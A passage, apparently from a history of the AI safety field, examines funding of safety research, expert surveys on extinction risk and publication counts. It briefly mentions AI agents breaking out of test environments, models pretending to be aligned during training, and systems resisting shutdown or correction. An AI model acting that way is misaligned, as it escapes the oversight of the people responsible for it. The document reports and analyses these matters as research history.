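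Britain acted faster and on a larger scale. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. At first, ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt such models as well as make them safe. By September its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had focused it on the dangers of the most advanced systems. He recruited Yarin Gal from Oxford and Krueger from Cambridge, and Bengio joined the advisory board. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

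The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who fear that discussing catastrophic risk distracts from present harms could reasonably cite this decision, although the government may have made it mainly for other political reasons.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency separately committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want an AI system to propose a plan, such as one for running a power grid, and a mathematical proof that the plan stays within agreed limits. A simpler program, which is easier to trust, would check the proof. The proof relies on a model of the grid, and much of the difficulty is in making that model accurate. Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024, more than a year after he became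 alarmed.

Canada created an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, which had paid for the neural network programme in 2004, runs one of its two research streams. *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister from the federal industry department (ISED), lists the institute's projects as of December 2025. CIFAR had funded ten one-off projects, on subjects such as misinformation and models that reflect human values, and two longer ones, on fake evidence in the courts and AI's bias against certain dialects. The government's stream had 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents.

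Much of this fits the ethics and fairness framing. The Canadian institute, which was created after warnings about loss of control, was paying for research on dialect bias nine months after its British counterpart had dropped bias as a topic. But Canada also put C$1 million into the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers working on keeping advanced AI under control.

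| Date | Funder | Recipient or programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | FLI, with Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 projects | about $7 million |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Bengio, Pineau and Precup | $2.4 million over four years |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Liang | $1.3 million over four years |
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Steinhardt's students | $1.1 million over three years |
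| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre (renewal) | $12.0 million over five years |
| February 2022 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | AI2050 (safety and much else) | $125 million over five years |
| *November 2022* | | *ChatGPT released* | |
| February 2023 | NSF and philanthropic partners | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million |
| April 2023 | British government | Taskforce, later an institute | £100 million |
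| 2024 | British government | Safeguarded AI | £59 million |
| November 2024 | Canadian government | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Call for technical proposals | about $40 million |

Philanthropists paid for safety research at Berkeley, Stanford and Mila years before most of the field took an interest, while governments paid little until 2023. Government money can't explain why Bengio or Hinton became worried, and it is more likely that their warnings led governments to provide some of that money.

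### Two per cent of a budget

Canada's 2024 federal budget gave the country's safety institute about 2% of a larger AI package. The rest included C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million to help start-ups and speed up adoption, C$100 million to help smaller businesses build and use AI, and C$50 million for workers whose jobs AI might affect.

ISED also reports that the government had invested C$3 billion in AI research, talent and infrastructure since 2017, or about C$350 million a year. The safety institute's C$10 million a year is about 3% of that, whereas the scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 had asked for a third. By the time of the briefing, the minister's main messages were about building infrastructure, helping Canadian companies grow and getting businesses to adopt AI. The government also promised to promote trust that Canadians' privacy and data were protected. The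 joint Canadian and German commitment to LawZero in 2026 changed these proportions, but it went to one laboratory with one main design.

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI research worldwide. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in American AI companies was $109 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field, or about 0.15% of that amount. Much of the $109 billion paid for things other than research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but there would still be a gap if only research were counted.

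### "Doom, Inc."

*Doom, Inc* (Brownell 2023), an investigation published in November 2023 by the Canadian business publication The Logic, described the movement behind the open letters as a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy had funded both FLI and the Center for AI Safety, the organisers of that year's two famous letters. It had also made at least six grants to researchers in Canada, paid the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate, and donated $30 million to OpenAI. That donation was larger than the university grants to Berkeley, Mila and Stanford described above combined.

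Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, replied that the institute had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. Bengio said he did not belong to either organisation or consider himself an effective altruist, and that he signed the letters to protect democracy and society. Hinton and Open Philanthropy did not respond, and the Center for AI Safety did not answer on the record.

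Brownell documents the coordination. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, showed her an email from FLI inviting him to sign the extinction statement too. Its subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". He thought about it and declined, because he considered the idea of AI wiping out humanity poorly founded. FLI, which donors had helped to fund, was using peer influence by inviting him to join famous colleagues. Rich Sutton said Bengio had personally asked him to sign the pause letter. He refused, and regarded the campaign as a deliberate attempt to change which opinions people consider respectable.

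A shared donor is weaker evidence about what anyone believes, because foundations look for people who already agree with them. Funded researchers would be more worried than others even if no grant had ever changed anyone's mind. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, became convinced of the danger through books he began reading in 2015. He had held that belief for years when a fund linked to effective altruism gave him $104,000 in 2022, which helped him start the group.

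The most relevant testimony about universities came from Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, who told Brownell that "academics are always craving funding." He thought the abundance of funding had probably influenced junior researchers' decisions about whether to enter the field and what to study. Cho knows how young professors make such decisions, but he was giving an impression and named no examples. Researchers can also choose a subject for its funding without having a strong view of the risk.

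### How a community recruits

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy looked beyond grants in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They used qualitative methods to study how forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice each helped to develop the community and keep it together.

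Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who wants to do good. She joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides on a career in AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. None of these steps requires anyone to pay her to believe something. At each one she meets more people who share her concern and fewer who don't, and people on the forums both suggest what to work on and discuss how good the work is. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this way.

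Their study explains well how donors can affect opinion without paying anyone for an opinion, but it is less suited to measuring how much they do. It describes one community, so it cannot show how many members would have become worried anyway, or how many students read the same books and lost interest. Academic fields that nobody considers suspicious also have summer schools, prizes and mentors. CIFAR built up deep learning itself with a small programme and an annual school for its members' students.

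Ahmed and colleagues also discuss the FTX Future Fund, which spent heavily on these activities in 2022. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its own estimates of AI risk far enough in either direction. It collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Concern about AI then rose faster than ever, even though one of the field's largest donors had just disappeared, which counts against money as the main cause of the 2023 shift. Money may still have contributed, because Open Philanthropy was still giving and organisations built with earlier grants could already draft a letter and find signatories.

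### A billion dollars a year

Funding grew most after leading researchers had become alarmed. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical research, such as models that pretend to be aligned during training. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and new professors could apply for money to start a laboratory. A first application took only 300 words. Open Philanthropy invited both experts and newcomers who had "barely thought about" the topics.

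Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, wrote that staff spend much of their time getting better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas to promising scientists. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), he reports that his team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. A colleague commented that Mendel had backed dozens of projects, and that many of the researchers would have worked on something other than safety without him. This is the most direct claim that grants changed what people worked on, but the colleague was trying to recruit more grantmakers, and the claim is more about people's work than their beliefs.

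Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of the programme attributes the urgency to forecasts that had shortened, largely because of rapid progress in AI, including agents that write software. The same progress had alarmed Bengio and Hinton, so funding and researchers' concern would have risen together to some extent even if neither had affected the other.

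A growing share of this money may bypass universities. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million for the independent laboratory Redwood Research. Universities are slow, but they bring together researchers who disagree. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

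Most philanthropic funding for AI safety also comes from one donor, Coefficient. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave roughly $400 million of the $550 million or so that the main philanthropic funders spent on AI safety in 2025. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million, in 27 grants. Academics have few alternatives if their ideas don't appeal to Coefficient's few technical grantmakers. Some of Coefficient's money is also distributed through personal networks. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that passes on $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers, but considers only people nominated by established experts.

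### What the grants changed

There is little evidence that a grant by itself persuaded a prominent professor that AI could escape human control. Bengio accepted a safety grant in 2017 and kept working on more capable systems. Krueger, Steinhardt and Russell were already worried before they received any safety funding. Money may matter more for students, who have to choose a subject and need a salary, but nobody seems to have followed a group of them for long enough to tell.

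The evidence that money let worried people act is much stronger. Without grants, Russell would have had no centre and Steinhardt would have had fewer students. Funding people who are already worried can make a field's opinions seem to have changed when they have not. If ten professors have been worried for years and a donor pays for each of them to hire five students, 50 new researchers will soon be publishing on the subject, even though none of the professors has changed their mind.

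Researchers certainly do relabel other work as safety research, but it is hard to measure how often. The NSF tried to prevent this by excluding proposals whose main route to safety was better performance on ordinary tasks. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2025 that it might ask them to explain how their projects related to its concerns about misaligned AI, though a capable applicant can write such an explanation for almost any project. Relabelled work can still be useful, since a method for detecting a model's uncertainty works equally well whatever its inventor believes about AI risk.

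FLI's first round could provide a fairer test than any of these cases. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its money. Someone could compare how many of those eight applicants were working on safety five years later with how many of the eight who came closest to getting a grant and failed. The two groups should have been about equally interested in safety at the start. But they are so small that even if six of the funded applicants had stayed in the field and only two of the others, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Coefficient now makes enough grants for the same comparison to include hundreds of people, if it kept records of those it turned down.

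### The pull of industry

Companies have paid researchers far more to build AI than foundations have paid them to study its safety. OpenAI, then a small non-profit, paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave Bengio and his co-investigators for four years of safety research. OpenAI also paid Pieter Abbeel, who helped found Russell's centre in 2016, $425,000 for about six months. Facebook hired Pineau to lead a new laboratory in Montreal within a few months of her safety grant, and DeepMind hired Precup to lead another. Both kept their posts at McGill.

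Some researchers have warned, against their own financial interest, that their field might be catastrophic. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google to do so. But salaries can affect what people study without changing what they think, and a student who is unsure about the risk has a strong financial reason to join a company and leave the question to others.

That choice has become less stark, because AI companies now hire safety researchers too. Schmidt Sciences lists Grosse under both the University of Toronto and Anthropic. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete, which makes it even harder for universities to keep these researchers. The biggest new philanthropic donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *Bulletin* expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. A professor who takes that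 money would be relying on the success of a company whose models the research may show to be unsafe.

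## What surveys and publication counts show about the wider field

Tens of thousands of people publish machine learning research each year, and most of them have never signed an open letter or applied for a safety grant. AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed such researchers since 2016, asking largely the same questions about AI's future each time. The researchers' answers are the best available evidence of whether views across the field changed along with Bengio's and Hinton's.

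### Three rounds of the same survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 authors from the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, of whom 352 answered. AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It ran the survey again in October 2023, after researchers had seen GPT-4, two famous open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two.

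Each time, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
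| Mean chance | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Even odds of such machines by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. In 2023, one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

Between 2022 and 2023, the median risk estimate stayed where it had been since 2016, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, far more than sampling error would produce. The venues added in 2023 probably don't explain the fall, since respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. These results suggest that ChatGPT did not frighten ordinary researchers.

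The date by which survey respondents gave even odds of such machines moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in 14 months. Some of the new forecasts were still too cautious. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove new theorems worthy of leading mathematics journals, but AI was producing such proofs within three years.

These results are compatible. People answering the question about outcomes are told to assume that the machines will exist, so someone who used to expect them in 2100 and now expects them in 2035 can give the same answer both times. Bengio had followed Russell's argument in 2019, and in 2023 he mainly changed his mind about how soon it would matter. Much of that change would have shown up in his answer about dates, and perhaps none of it in his answer about extinction. So researchers may have come to feel more urgency while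 the figure stayed at 5%. The stable figure does show that most of them did not come to think advanced AI was more dangerous in itself.

Nearly all of the increase in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, and much of it may have come before GPT-3. In another survey of machine learning researchers, carried out in 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that 68% already wanted safety to have more priority. They had reworded many of AI Impacts' questions, including the definition of safety, so the figure is only roughly comparable with AI Impacts' results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, reports the forecasts from the same survey.

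Opinion may have moved further since 2023. In that year's survey, 35% of respondents said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 38% if it progressed faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the newer one came out after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and that probably made some difference. AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024, but its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon".

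### How much the wording matters

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", two of which they had used in 2022.

| Possible cause | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
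| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the probability at 10% or more. These answers barely changed after ChatGPT's release, although each 2022 figure comes from only about 150 people.

The answers are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same kind of mistake in the 1980s, when people judged a detailed story more probable than a general statement that included it. Naming a cause probably helps people imagine the outcome.

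Wording affects dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of machines that can do every task, and the other half how probable such machines were by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both gaps are larger than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT. A single date from such a survey therefore means very little, but the shift is still real because AI Impacts kept its wording the same between rounds.

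The most troubling result comes from a separate study of college graduates by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some of the graduates saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than the other graduates'. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that a researcher who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right for people who work with probabilities, and the many who wrote 10% or 50% seem unlikely to have meant something minuscule.

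Blake Richards compared the surveys to asking palaeontologists about a dinosaur's colour. His comparison is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 9%, but a weaker objection to using the surveys as a record of opinion. They show that some people who worked on AI worried about extinction, which was easy to deny before 2016.

### Who answers

Most people did not answer, and 15% is a small enough share to matter. If every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey would have given less than 10%, the true share giving at least that much would be 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. That is an absurdly pessimistic assumption. Suppose instead that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others. The true share, p, would then satisfy

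2p ÷ (1 + p) = 0.38,

which gives about 23%. That would still be a lot of people for a danger many of them supposedly thought absurd.

AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly people already worried about AI. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Bostrom and Müller were less careful in an earlier survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the letter they sent to 100 highly cited AI researchers in the early 2010s, which said that the answers would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "dangers". The experts in that survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

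Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines provide the strongest evidence against a large bias. They had little reason to take part out of fear, yet their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and they gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Yao and the other senior Chinese scientists may therefore have been less unusual among their colleagues than Bengio was among his.

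The participants who agreed to be named include both Bengio and Richards, so the survey at least reached people on both sides. Open Philanthropy paid for it, but it is hard to see how its funding could have produced the same median among people who had never considered the question.

Safety specialists give much higher estimates in surveys. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* lists one sent to about 117 people, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Russell's centre at Berkeley. The 44 who replied gave median risk estimates of 20% or 30%, depending on the question. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, so these figures are weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

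### What researchers think other researchers believe

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues, including Samuel Bowman, surveyed people who work on natural language processing. Their main results come from 327 researchers who had published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, roughly 5% of those eligible. Of these, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. The question covers weapons accidents as well as machines that pursue their own goals, so Richards could have agreed with it without fearing superintelligence.

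Michael and colleagues also asked language researchers to predict how others would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that larger models and more data could solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% did, so respondents had apparently overestimated the size of a vocal minority.

Peer influence depends on what people think their colleagues believe. Krueger remembers extinction as a taboo subject in deep learning, yet in 2016 the median respondent to an anonymous survey already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Many researchers may have assumed that they were alone in taking the risk seriously, but this is a guess, because nobody asked them in 2016 what they thought their colleagues would say about extinction.

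Researchers could also give the risk a substantial probability and still think that much of the public concern about it was misinformed. In 2023, 55% of those surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Explaining the argument to them

Vael Gates, who interviewed David Duvenaud in February 2022, led a project that presented the arguments for AI risk to 97 researchers that winter. Most had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

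The interviewees were split fairly evenly on whether advanced AI would be hard to align and whether it would have reasons to resist being switched off. Those who disagreed with these claims often said developers would test a system before releasing it, or would simply not give it a dangerous objective. Others pointed out that humans are badly aligned with one another too. Hadfield-Menell and Russell had been working in Berkeley for six years on the problem of dangerous objectives, but few interviewees seemed to know their work.

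When the interviewers contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This was before ChatGPT, so surprise at that model cannot explain the effect. The result is unusually direct evidence that talking to someone can change a researcher's mind. But the researchers had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger about the subject, they were reporting on themselves to their interviewers, and there was no comparison group.

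Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that many still did not know the basic arguments for catastrophic risk. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people could control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety concepts.

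Concern about AI risk could easily be the cause of familiarity with the safety arguments and not its result, because people read about things that worry them. Skeptics' unfamiliarity with the arguments is also poor evidence that the arguments are right, and some skeptics, such as LeCun and Sutton, know them well and reject them. Field's result is more useful as a description of ordinary researchers, whose lack of concern often reflects a lack of interest rather than a considered objection.

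### How to find a safety paper

In the most widely quoted count, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found about 30,000 AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period, so growth was well under way before ChatGPT.

Publication counts depend heavily on how AI safety research is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote CSET's definition, which is research on the causes of "unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and on tools to make them safe and reliable. This covers both a model that tries to escape its developers and one that mistakes a muddy stop sign for a speed limit sign.

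Roytburg and Miller, whose co-authorship map came up at the start of this history, illustrate how the counting method changes the total. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to judge, from the title and abstract of each match, whether the paper was really about either subject.

| What counts as a safety paper | Papers | Share of all papers |
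|---|---|---|
| Contains any safety or ethics term | 11,831 | 11.6% |
| Language model confirms safety or ethics as the subject | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| Confirmed, with at least one safety term | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Confirmed, with safety terms only | 2,874 | 2.8% |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred definition includes work on bias and privacy, so the figure that fits it would be close to 6.3%. The figure for work on loss of control would be much lower than 2.8%, because the safety terms include "explainability", "testing" and "validation".

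Keyword searches easily overcount safety papers because most papers are about something else. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety. A search that finds 90% of them and wrongly matches only 5% of the rest will return 180 safety papers and 490 others, for a total more than three times the true number. Roytburg and Miller's search was least accurate for language-processing conferences, where the model rejected 65% of the matches. At ICLR, a general machine learning conference, it rejected under 2%. A raw keyword count would therefore have greatly overstated language researchers' interest in the subject.

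Keywords also change meaning. In 2015, "alignment" in a language-processing paper usually meant matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, but by 2023 it often meant training a chatbot to follow instructions politely. A team that made its chatbot more polite might have called the work "fine-tuning" in 2020 and "alignment" in 2024, which would look like growth in safety research in a keyword count.

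In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) avoided some of these problems by reading the papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383. The largest group dealt with problems caused by noise and outliers, such as classifiers failing when some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines modifying themselves or resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

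Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the fear of extinction and continues a long tradition of safety engineering. They are right about the literature they read, but their method helped to produce this conclusion. Their search terms included "robust", which almost always appears in papers on noisy labels, but a paper on power-seeking might contain none of the terms. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. They stopped searching on 1 November 2023, when few papers begun after GPT-4 could have passed peer review.

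### How far apart are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed within one camp. They also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate researchers. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random.

The gap is real but smaller than the paper's word "schism" suggests. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other in five steps, and an ethics researcher was slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to a typical colleague in ethics. Safety researchers were more tightly connected, at 23.6%, which is consistent with a community whose members meet at the same events and apply to the same few funders.

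Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowers the figure to 53%. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific authors, so this one would be fragile even if the two camps got on well.

### Did safety research replace ethics research?

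Roytburg and Miller counted almost as many papers purely about safety (2,874) as purely about ethics (2,959) at these conferences, plus 609 that mixed the two. Stanford's AI Index found that papers on responsible AI, a category that includes fairness, privacy and safety, rose 29% at leading conferences, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. The increase suggests that researchers added safety work to a growing subject, though the total could hide a shift from one topic to another.

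In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 worrying scenarios listed. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed by dangerous groups making powerful weapons and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations at 73% each, and worsening inequality at 71%. None of these scenarios requires people to lose control of AI. Grace and colleagues also added work on bias to the examples of safety research they gave some respondents, and it made no detectable difference to how much priority those respondents wanted safety to have. Most researchers apparently did not see work on bias and work on safety as rivals, so the 70% who wanted more safety research were not necessarily asking for more work on extinction.

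Publication counts cannot show what researchers would have studied if ChatGPT had never appeared. A student who wrote a thesis on deceptive models in 2025 might have written about fairness instead, and ethics research might have grown faster than it did.

### Universities or companies?

Most of the growth in safety papers must have come from universities. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. That is about 31 a year, compared with an average of 479 a year purely about safety at the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied. Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition, so the companies' share would be larger if both counts used the same one, but not large enough to change the conclusion. In China, too, most of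 the key groups that Concordia AI identified were at universities.

For research on loss of control, the companies matter far more than these totals suggest. They control access to the most capable models. They also publish important results as blog posts and technical reports, which databases of conference papers leave out, and they can keep other results private. Company researchers appear to be about as worried as academics. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both groups.
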